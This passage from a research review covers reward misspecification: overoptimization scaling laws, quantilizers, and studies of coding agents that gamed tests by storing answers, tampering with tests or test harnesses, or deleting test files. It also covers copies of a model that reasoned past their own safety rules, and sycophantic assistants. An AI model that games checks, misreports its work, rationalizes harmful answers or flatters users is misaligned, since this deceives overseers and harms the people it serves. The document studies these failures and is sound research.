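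Calculating exact regret requires the best possible score in each maze, which designers usually don't know. The more realistic version estimated regret using the best score the agent had ever achieved in that maze. This estimate caused problems in a task where the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests. The mazes that could reveal whether a mouse valued keys for themselves had 10 keys and only 3 chests, because such a mouse would waste time there collecting too many keys. If it has never opened more than one chest in a maze where it could open three, the estimated best score is one chest, so opening one chest counts as zero regret. In this task, the editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training on random mazes.

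*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) also finds that existing regret estimates fail to pick out challenging cases. It proposes a better estimate, intended to improve general performance rather than to prevent wrong goals.

The other weakness is that the adversary has to find mazes that distinguish the goals. Most of the methods Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested stopped working once such mazes became rare enough, because the adversary seldom found one to store and repeat. When such mazes never appeared, a method worked only if its edits could create them. A thin spike is an extreme case of the same problem, since the adversary can't train the system on a state it never finds. The researchers hope that more capable AI systems will also make more capable adversaries.

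Their guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare cases, which they note may not be true in practice. The cheese task meets this condition because its reward always depends on reaching the cheese, but training on human approval does not. If approval is the reward, the persuasive false report has zero regret because no other report earns more approval, so the adversary selects other cases. A program that returns stored answers to every test has zero regret for the same reason.

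## How the outcome depends on the way the goal is pursued

In the railway example, the same wrong goal did little harm under a weak optimizer but crashed the trains under a strong one. The kind of optimizer also matters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* illustrates this with a model that has five possible outputs and a proxy that badly overrates the two rarest.

| Output | How often the model gives it | True reward | Proxy reward |
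|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Best-of-N sampling raises the expected true reward from 0.31 with one draw to 0.68 with eight. The reward then falls to 0.29 with 100 draws and 0.10 with 1,000, because by then E is almost always among the draws and gets selected. The Boltzmann optimizer, which reweights all five outputs at once, peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at the highest power tested. A third optimizer, a stand-in for rewriting a prompt, can shift probability only in one fixed direction and by a limited amount. It ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate probability on E.

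That limit protects only against errors the optimizer can't reach. It doesn't help when the proxy instead gives its highest score, 0.90, to the worthless output A, because the model already produces A half the time. All three optimizers then make things worse, and the restricted one ends at 0.04.

### Errors that training ignores and errors that trap it

Developers usually train language models on rewards by *policy gradient*. The model produces outputs, and each update makes an output more likely if its reward is above the model's current average and less likely if it is below. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out which outputs gain probability. In their simplest case, each output y has its own adjustable score inside the model, and a higher score makes the output more likely. During training the score changes at the rate

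π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the output's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the average reward.

The first factor explains why an error on a rare output has little effect. Suppose the persuasive false report earns the highest possible reward, but the model writes it only once in a million attempts. The formula then multiplies the reward's effect by a millionth. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on outputs that are improbable enough at the start, training on either gives nearly the same policy.

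The behavior on which the two rewards disagree must start out much rarer if training lasts longer. If the reward error is 1 and the two policies must stay within 0.01 of each other, the formula can require a starting probability below about one in a million for one unit of training time, and below one in 24 billion for two. The proof also assumes that the two rewards agree on everything else. Approval and benefit don't, because they also disagree about mild flattery, which is common, and rewarding mild flattery could make stronger flattery more common.

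A wrong reward is also usually harmless if it is below the model's average reward, because the output then becomes less likely. It does harm if the output was actually the best one.

Some errors even speed up learning. Shang and colleagues used rewards of 1 for the best answer, 0.8 for a mediocre one, and −1 for all the others. The starting probabilities below are added for illustration.

| Answer | Starting probability | Rate with correct rewards | Rate if the mediocre answer gets −1 |
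|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Mediocre | 0.20 | 0.284 | −0.004 |

With correct rewards, the mediocre answer's score rises about 18 times as fast as the best answer's. The model soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, which raises its average reward to almost 0.8. The best answer's reward is now only slightly above average, and the model gives that answer even more rarely than before, so its score rises very slowly. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Wrongly giving the mediocre answer a reward of −1 prevents the delay.

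The same mistake hurts best-of-N badly. With ten draws and correct rewards, the expected true reward in this example is 0.65. If the proxy gives the mediocre answer −1, it drops to −0.48, because the best answer is missing from the ten draws about 90% of the time and the proxy scores mediocre and bad answers the same. So whether this error helps or hurts depends on whether the designers use the reward to train the model or to choose among its answers.

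Training may also stall at a common bad answer if the proxy gives it a middling reward, even though the best answer still has the highest score. Shang and colleagues therefore count two kinds of error as harmful. The proxy can score a bad output above the best one, which can cause reward hacking, or it can score a bad output just high enough to hold learning back.

The theory makes three simplifying assumptions. The model is a *linear softmax policy*, in which each output has a fixed list of features and training adjusts only how much each feature counts. There is a single input, so learning to answer one question never affects another. Each update uses the exact average over all possible outputs, whereas real training estimates it from a sample. The theorem about traps also assumes that outputs share no features. When the best and mediocre answers have similar features, learning one can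 help with the other, and the trap may disappear.

An experiment with a real language model suggests that traps can still occur without these assumptions. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave one point only if the answer satisfied both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the model could learn only that one under partial credit but both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. Partial credit sometimes worked better, even in some cases where the all-or-nothing reward failed. A coding agent that earns reward for each test it passes might similarly get stuck on programs that pass only the easy tests.

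### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which it scores the better answer higher. If some errors are harmless and others helpful, accuracy should be a poor guide to the results of training. Shang and colleagues tested this by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They also tried a modified accuracy measure that doesn't penalize a wrong ranking if all the worse answers score below the language model's average. The modified measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4, and some correlations were negative.

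Another of their adjustments gave less weight to errors on answers the model was unlikely to produce. It didn't consistently help, so errors on rare answers were probably not the main reason accuracy was such a poor predictor.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason. A reward model's accuracy depends only on the order of its rewards, but policy gradient also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a model gives a good and a bad answer equally often. A reward model that assigns them rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them perfectly, but by the formula above, training raises the good answer's score at a rate of only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With rewards of 1 and −1, the rate is 0.5, a hundred times as high.

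Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't always fix this. A reward model can use most of its scale on answers that the language model almost never gives, and score all the common ones nearly alike. Razin and colleagues prove that when rewards vary little across the model's likely answers, true reward rises slowly, however accurate the ranking. A reward model that gives clearly different scores to one language model's answers may score another's nearly alike, so the best reward model to train with depends on the language model. EPIC and STARC can't detect this difference because they don't account for the learner's starting behavior.

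In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several rewards put on a common scale. One reward ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave the answers similar scores. It raised true reward more slowly than reward models that ranked only about 60 to 66% of the model's own answers correctly. One of these imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward for the first couple of passes through the data, but the advantage was temporary. In longer runs with a proxy, true reward levels off sooner and may fall, so a reward model that speeds up early training isn't necessarily safe.

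Best-of-N does not have this problem because it only picks the top-scoring answer. A reward model that ranks answers perfectly is therefore always the best choice, even if the scores it gives them are nearly equal.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the same split between selection and training. The benchmark mostly requires a reward model to pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results when each reward model chose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding. The researchers also trained a language model with each of 17 reward models. Low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor training results, but reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good results. Some of the top scorers produced poor results because they were built from a different line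 of models than the language model being trained.

The high correlation for selection is not very surprising, because choosing among 16 answers is close to what the benchmark measures. Choosing among 16 answers is also weak optimization, so it would seldom expose a very rare error.

### True reward as optimization increases

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of what happens under stronger optimization. Because human ratings are expensive, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized against the proxies and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

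Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold reward was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N sampling
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy and the method. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = 2, which takes about 150 samples. The whole gain is gone at d = 4, or about 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher peaks.

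Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, before reaching the same stages of the curve. So the same KL divergence can reflect very different amounts of optimization, depending on the method. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Penalizing KL divergence during reinforcement learning had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping early.

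The gold model stands in for the people who rate answers, so these curves show the loss from a bad model of approval. They don't include any further loss from the difference between approval and benefit, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge this omission as the main limitation.

Later work has found the same shape with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, for several ways of selecting among samples, that expected true reward has at most one peak, and gives an algorithm for stopping there. The algorithm needs some samples of the true reward to find the peak, and designers may not have them for a goal like benefit.

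The most direct successor is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who study how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K).

More optimization helps only until K reaches about log M, after which the proxy provides no more information. The benefit of more data grows very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

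Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 samples per question. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%. The data therefore hardly distinguish the two, though they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The formula describes the height of the peak but doesn't predict how far true reward falls beyond it. The theory also assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a bell curve, so it doesn't cover a small group of answers that are all disastrous for the same reason.

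Sometimes true reward stays flat as proxy reward rises, rather than peaking and then falling. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that favored surface features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, but true reward stayed near zero. A developer who watched only for a decline in true reward would have missed the problem.

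The decline can also sometimes be avoided. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that performance under standard best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, as usual, but kept improving when the researchers lowered the scores of unusual answers. To detect these, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and counted an answer as unusual if the prediction was bad. This works to the extent that the second network makes bad predictions on overrated answers, so it might miss ordinary flattery.

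### Stopping short of the maximum

A *quantilizer* is designed to avoid extreme options. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as an alternative to agents that always take the highest-scoring action. It starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

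As an invented example, suppose a careful human assistant is equally likely to write any of 1,000 reports. One is persuasive but false, and scores 9 for approval and −5 for benefit. Another 99 are good and score 8 on both, and the other 900 are ordinary and score 5 on both.

| Rule | Chance of the false report | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the person (q = 1) | 0.1% | 5.29 |
| Pick from the top 10% | 1% | 7.87 |
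| Pick from the top 1% | 10% | 6.70 |
| Take the most approved report | 100% | −5 |

A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of actions makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that this limits the expected harm. Picking from the top 10% causes at most 10 times the expected harm of the base distribution, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times. These limits hold even if the designers don't know what the proxy left out.

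The drawback is that a quantilizer also limits how often it takes very good unusual actions. If a report worth 100 appears once in a million draws from the base distribution, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% selects it at most once in 100,000 times. The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If people write the false report one time in ten, the same quantilizer may write it every time.

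MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A series of decisions may weaken their guarantee. An agent that makes ten separate choices, each from the top 10%, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 10 billion times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Choosing the whole plan at once keeps the factor at 10, but the agent then needs a base distribution over whole plans.

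*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that quantilization gives the best guarantee when the proxy may greatly overrate actions but can underrate them only to a limited extent. In the opposite case, either plain imitation or full optimization has the better guarantee. Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations in three simulated tasks. In one, a robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward, so the fully optimized agent leaned and fell over. Quantilizers beat full optimization in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, and only when they learned from the top 1% of demonstrations.

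Those quantilizers only approximated the ideal rule, because each was a network trained to copy the best demonstrations. According to a reply in a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### From training to an agent that searches

The fragility argument is about a trained agent's own search, so results about training bear on it only indirectly. An error that is harmless in training can do great damage in that later search. Suppose the persuasive false report is so rare in training that its reward hardly affects the model. The model may still learn from the ordinary reports to aim for approval. If it later searches millions of possible reports, it can find and choose the false one. The theorem about rare outputs doesn't exclude this, because it covers how likely each output becomes during training, not what a later search would select.

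An agent that searches is also less likely to get stuck on mediocre answers, as long as it can find the better options. The outcome then depends mostly on how its goal ranks the options at the very top. The best-of-N results therefore model the fragility argument more closely than the policy-gradient results do. They are still a weak version of it, because best-of-N only samples the model's ordinary outputs, and a capable planner could construct options that such sampling would almost never produce.

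*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies a setting somewhat closer to a deployed agent, in which a robot's model turns images and instructions into movements. At run time, a separate verifier scores candidate actions for safety and progress, and the robot takes the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favored actions that the verifier had scored too highly. With 75 candidates, choosing partly at random helped only modestly, and no single amount of randomness was best for both safety and finishing the task. The failure appeared even though the search was very small and the robot's model was not trying to fool the verifier.

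Such attempts are a reason to distrust extrapolation from the measured curves. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the scaling laws may no longer hold once models can. They found that a policy of 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy about as much as one of 1.2 billion, but they compared only these two sizes, both far less capable than the agents of 2026. The result is therefore weak evidence that more capable models would exploit a flawed judge no more than weaker ones do.

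## What coding agents show about passing tests and being correct

Gao and colleagues needed a large reward model to stand in for human judgment. With software, researchers can measure the intended goal more closely by running the finished program on tests that the agent never saw. Zhao and colleagues did this in *SpecBench*, where coding agents built 30 programs from scratch. The reference versions ranged from a parser for a common data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000 lines.

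Each task had a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking one feature. The agent could run these tests and revise its code. Each task also had an average of 93 hidden tests, which checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests separately checked joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test might require one query that did all three. The hidden tests added no requirements, because the specification already covered using the features together. The reference program passed both sets.

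Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the pass rate on visible tests minus the pass rate on hidden tests. One agent's database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 points. The agent had written separate code for each feature, so the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table.

This gap measures how much the visible tests overstate the result, which isn't quite the same as outcome distance. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero but is as bad as possible, so the hidden pass rate alone is a better guide to the outcome. In *SpecBench* the two measures mostly agree because nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests.

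Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (the paper's abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Size is only a rough predictor, though, with an R² of 0.21.

Zhao and colleagues explain the trend by the number of ways in which features can interact. Ten features make 45 pairs, for example, and 100 make 4,950. But the longest tasks also had fewer visible tests relative to program size. The shortest group of tasks averaged 53 visible tests and the longest averaged 54, although the longest programs were about nine times as large. Some of the trend may therefore reflect thinner testing rather than task length itself.

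### Better models and longer searches

More capable models had smaller gaps, with capability measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many subjects. Even the strongest models had some gap. Strong and weak models passed about the same share of visible tests, so a developer who looked only at those tests could not have told which model had written the better program.

Longer searches didn't have the same effect. An outer loop repeatedly prompted each agent to improve its program, and two of the three search methods used visible test scores to decide which version to keep or build on. The typical gap never disappeared as the search went on, and the worst gaps often grew. No search method was best for every agent, and Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three.

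In one search for a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, searching longer made the outcome worse. The agent first wrote a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version merely recognized the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the real compiler. This is the same kind of selection as in the argument for value fragility.

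A more capable model writes more programs that work, so a program with a high visible score is more likely to be one of them. But a longer search gives the agent more chances to find a program that scores well without working. The first effect fits Grace's expectation that better learners come closer to what people want, and the second fits the warning that strong optimization finds a proxy's errors. *SpecBench* doesn't show which effect is larger when developers give a much more capable model a much longer search, which is the case that matters most to both sides.

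Adding visible tests that combined features had mixed results. In the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent could evidently do much better when the tests required it. In the compiler task, the gap grew by 25 points, and in several others it barely changed.

A test set can also omit what the developers didn't think to check. Zhao and colleagues examined a 186,000-line compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had tested it on a standard set of more than 900 valid programs, and it handled all of them. It passed 97.8% of *SpecBench*'s visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It failed mostly by accepting invalid programs, such as one that gave a function too many inputs, because the standard set had never tested whether the compiler rejected anything.

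In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an attribute missing from the proxy falls to its lowest possible value. Nothing that extreme happened here, probably because rejecting bad programs conflicts very little with running good ones.

### Wrong goal or lack of skill

A failed hidden test doesn't show why the program is wrong. The agent may have aimed for a working database without knowing how to build one, or only to pass the visible tests. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features that worked alone but not together were much more common. They call any positive gap reward hacking, but most of it looks more like poor design than pursuit of the wrong goal.

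In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) ruled out lack of skill as an explanation by changing the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one version, a test expected the wrong value, such as 3 where the correct answer was 2. In another, two tests required incompatible results. A program that follows the description fails, so an agent that passes must have put the tests ahead of the description. The researchers told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed, and not to change the tests or tailor their code to pass them.

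Even so, on tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one wrong value and 54% of those with incompatible tests. It passed 2.9% of the self-contained programming problems with one wrong value. Models were also more likely to pass the altered tasks when the original versions were easy, which is further evidence that lack of skill was not the reason.

But small changes in the instructions had a large effect. On the self-contained problems with incompatible tests, GPT-5's rate was above 85% when the instructions only told it to follow the description and leave the tests alone. With the strict instructions, it fell to 1%. On the real projects, the rate fell only from 66% to 54%.

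The set-up may also have made it hard for agents to stop. They were supposed to stop at a flawed test, but the program running them kept reporting failures and prompting them to try again. When Zhong and colleagues let them end the task and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate on those project tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

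A system with a fixed goal of passing tests would have little reason to take that exit. The OpenAI models' behavior fits better with an uncertain idea of what the user wanted, which led them to favor the tests unless something clearly pointed the other way. Programmers often learn what the user wants from tests, so one wrong value is easy to mistake for a correction to the description. That excuse is weaker when two tests contradict each other and passing both requires a trick.

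*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) uses a more ordinary setting in which most tasks are solvable. Three coding agents received 154 hard programming problems and could read and edit the test files. Automated checks flagged suspicious solutions for human review. The table covers the 145 problems whose tests matched their descriptions.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (2.5 Pro) |
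|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Shortcut that works only for some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Stored answers to the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |

In the remaining cases, Gemini's solutions were correct, but it edited or deleted the testing files. Most failures were therefore honest. On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the stated rules, and the agents stored answers far more often, on four, three and two of the nine. Nine problems are too few to compare the agents, but they cheated most when an honest solution couldn't pass, which fits *ImpossibleBench*.

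Hidden tests alone would have misclassified several solutions. Claude Code wrote six that passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Of these, two were honest attempts, three were shortcuts and only one used stored answers. Three other shortcuts passed all the tests, including the hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues found that a language model that read the code detected cheating more accurately than hidden tests did.

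The evidence on whether better models cheat less is mixed. In *ImpossibleBench*, more capable models generally passed more of the impossible tasks, though newer Claude models passed fewer than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues later tested models up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that a fixed set of problems gets easier for newer models, which may now cheat on harder tasks instead. The smaller gaps of strong models in *SpecBench* therefore seem to be evidence mainly of greater skill, not of better goals.

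### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even hidden tests may miss things that programmers care about. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 changes written by AI. Maintainers decide which changes enter a project. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written each change.

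Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them human-written changes that their projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR divided the AI results by that figure, so a model with 34% approval scored 50%. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

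Some of the rejected changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, which shows that a program can pass its tests and still be incorrect. Others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which doesn't make them incorrect but means they fell short of the broader goal of code that people can maintain. METR also cautions that the models had one attempt each, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, and that better prompting might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

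*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers wrote the requirements for tasks from their own projects. A solution scores zero if it fails any requirement that would stop a maintainer from accepting it. Otherwise, its score depends on the weighted requirements it meets.

One task required a new function for printing warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning, then sent the other lines directly to the same destination. The output was correct, but if someone later changed where the function sent its messages, only the first line would go to the new destination. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the code. A model can therefore score low on this benchmark by writing code that works now but may cause problems later.

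Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) has larger tasks and stricter requirements, some of which test thoroughness. For example, a user reports a bug in one part of a program, and the same bug exists in a similar part that the user didn't mention. The goal "fix the bug where the user saw it" is very close to "fix the bug", but only the second leads an agent to look for the other copy.

| Model | Score on 2.0 | Score on the earlier version 1.1 |
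|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The two strongest models lost about 10 points on the harder benchmark, and the other two lost more than 20. As in *SpecBench*, stronger models stayed closer to what people wanted when the instructions left more unsaid. But the scores combine skill at coding, skill at guessing what the user wants and willingness to do the extra work, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the stronger models' advantage.

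### Tests as a training reward

When developers train a model on test results, faulty tests can change what the model learns by rewarding wrong programs or penalizing correct ones. OpenAI points out that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because programmers wrote them to check one particular change rather than every correct solution. METR found that tests rejected a correct program in only one of 27 problems, but those problems came from a benchmark that people had already screened for bad tests.

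Training data has usually had less screening. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) gives examples of flawed tasks built automatically from real code changes. Some descriptions referred to private conversations that the model couldn't see, and some tests checked behavior unrelated to the description. One kind of test required a program to reproduce a spelling mistake. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, used an AI judge to remove such tasks. Training on the remaining tasks gave better results on two coding benchmarks and similar results on a third.

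A model can still pass good tests in the wrong way after the bad ones are removed. The Qwen Team reviewed one model's behavior during training and compared several kinds of suspicious behavior with how often the attempts passed. Overall, 60% of attempts passed.

| Behavior | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding an existing solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
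| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |

Given these figures, policy gradient would tend to encourage finding existing solutions and discourage both kinds of tampering. But the figures are only correlations. A model may tamper with tests mainly when it is already stuck, and tampering could then still improve its chances.

The Qwen Team then trained a model with a monitor that looked for forbidden shortcuts and reduced the reward when it found one. AI agents regularly reviewed new attempts and added shortcuts to the monitor's list. The results below are averages over three benchmarks, and the last row is the sum of the two rows above it.

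| Share of tasks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who compared only total pass rates would have chosen the model trained without the monitor, even though the model trained with it solved one and a half times as many tasks without a detected shortcut. Late in the training run without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high while honest success fell sharply. However, the same monitor helped score the model trained with it, so any shortcut the monitor missed counts as honest success, and the real improvement could be smaller.

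This also limits what designers can conclude from a high reward. A test suite is an evaluator in Turner's sense. The Qwen Team expects any fixed evaluator to stop working as models improve, so developers would have to keep rebuilding it. That is plausible, but the team's results cover only one period of model improvement.

### Conduct outside the tests

A habit of gaming tests would be more worrying if it changed what a model did elsewhere. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. They trained copies to follow a set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They then trained the original model and some of these copies in coding environments that rewarded gaming evaluations.

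The original model's rate of passing impossible programming problems rose from 3% to 38%. The copies trained on the rules learned to game the coding tests too. Adding questions about the rules, which made up about a quarter of each training step, didn't reduce the gaming. The copies learned to support the rules in conversation, but this didn't carry over to coding.

The rule still had some effect in other tasks. In one set, the prompt describes a flawed grading method, such as scoring a thank-you note by counting words like "grateful". After the coding training, the copies exploited such methods about half as often as the original model. The copies took harmful actions slightly more often in a separate test of AI agents, but extreme misbehavior stayed near zero. One group of copies lied more, though ordinary training on fixing bugs also increased lying.

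In this experiment, learning to pass tests dishonestly mostly changed the model's behavior on tasks similar to its training. Khursheed and colleagues used one small model and only environments designed to be easy to exploit, so larger models in more varied training may behave differently. They also found that, on tasks from real software projects, monitors caught a smaller share of the copies' cheating than of the original model's. The copies seemed to cheat on tasks where cheating was harder to notice.

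A second experiment rewarded copies of the model for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. Before 92% of their harmful answers, the copies reasoned that their rules didn't apply, for instance because a homemade blade was "just a small weapon". The original model did so before 34% of its harmful answers. The copies could still refer to the rule against causing harm, but they now read it so narrowly that it no longer stopped them.

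## What models trained on human approval show

Researchers can run an agent's program on hidden tests, but they have no such test for whether advice was good for the person who received it. Instead, they have to choose a measure of benefit, such as whether a purchase met the buyer's needs, and compare it with the user's rating. Most of this work is about *sycophancy*, AI assistants' tendency to agree with users and flatter them when criticism would be more useful.

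In many of the studies, researchers instruct a model to flatter instead of training it on approval. These studies measure how far the proxy can diverge from the intended goal, but they don't show which goal training produces, and there is less evidence about that.

### Advice about personal conflicts

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either sided with them or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effects of sycophantic replies on seven-point scales.

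| Measure | First imagined dispute study | Second imagined dispute study | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for more | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also wrote a letter to the other person in the imagined dispute. Half of those who had read the sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

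The effect is probably smaller than these figures. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they told the non-sycophantic chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The third experiment therefore compared a sycophantic chatbot with a harshly critical one, and some participants may have disliked being condemned. The researchers didn't include a neutral version because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

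Some people in the third experiment may not have owed an apology either, since nobody had judged who was at fault. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm, though a Reddit vote is a rough standard for judging fault. All three experiments measured what people intended to do, not whether they later made peace.

The flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems did. Cheng and colleagues found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

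### Flattery compared with correction, and with no help at all

Benefit is easier to measure when a task has a right answer. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to debug two machine-learning programs, each with a different chatbot. One chatbot went along with the student's mistaken ideas and the other corrected them. Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the chatbot that corrected them and 5% with the one that went along. The 5% was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

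Yet the students rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. A developer who trained on those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that worked. The sample was small, and results varied widely between students. The researchers had also given the system the solutions to help it recognize misconceptions, and an ordinary assistant often couldn't recognize them as reliably.

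More sycophancy doesn't always earn more approval. In a study by Naveed and Fain, an assistant told to put accuracy first still gave the right answer 82% of the time after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one, compared with 60% for the unmodified assistant and 9% for the most sycophantic version. People rated the unmodified assistant about as highly as the sycophantic versions, and rated only the accuracy-first assistant lower. Naveed and Fain can't say whether this was because it disagreed or because of its tone. They also measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they don't know whether anyone would have preferred a wrong answer.

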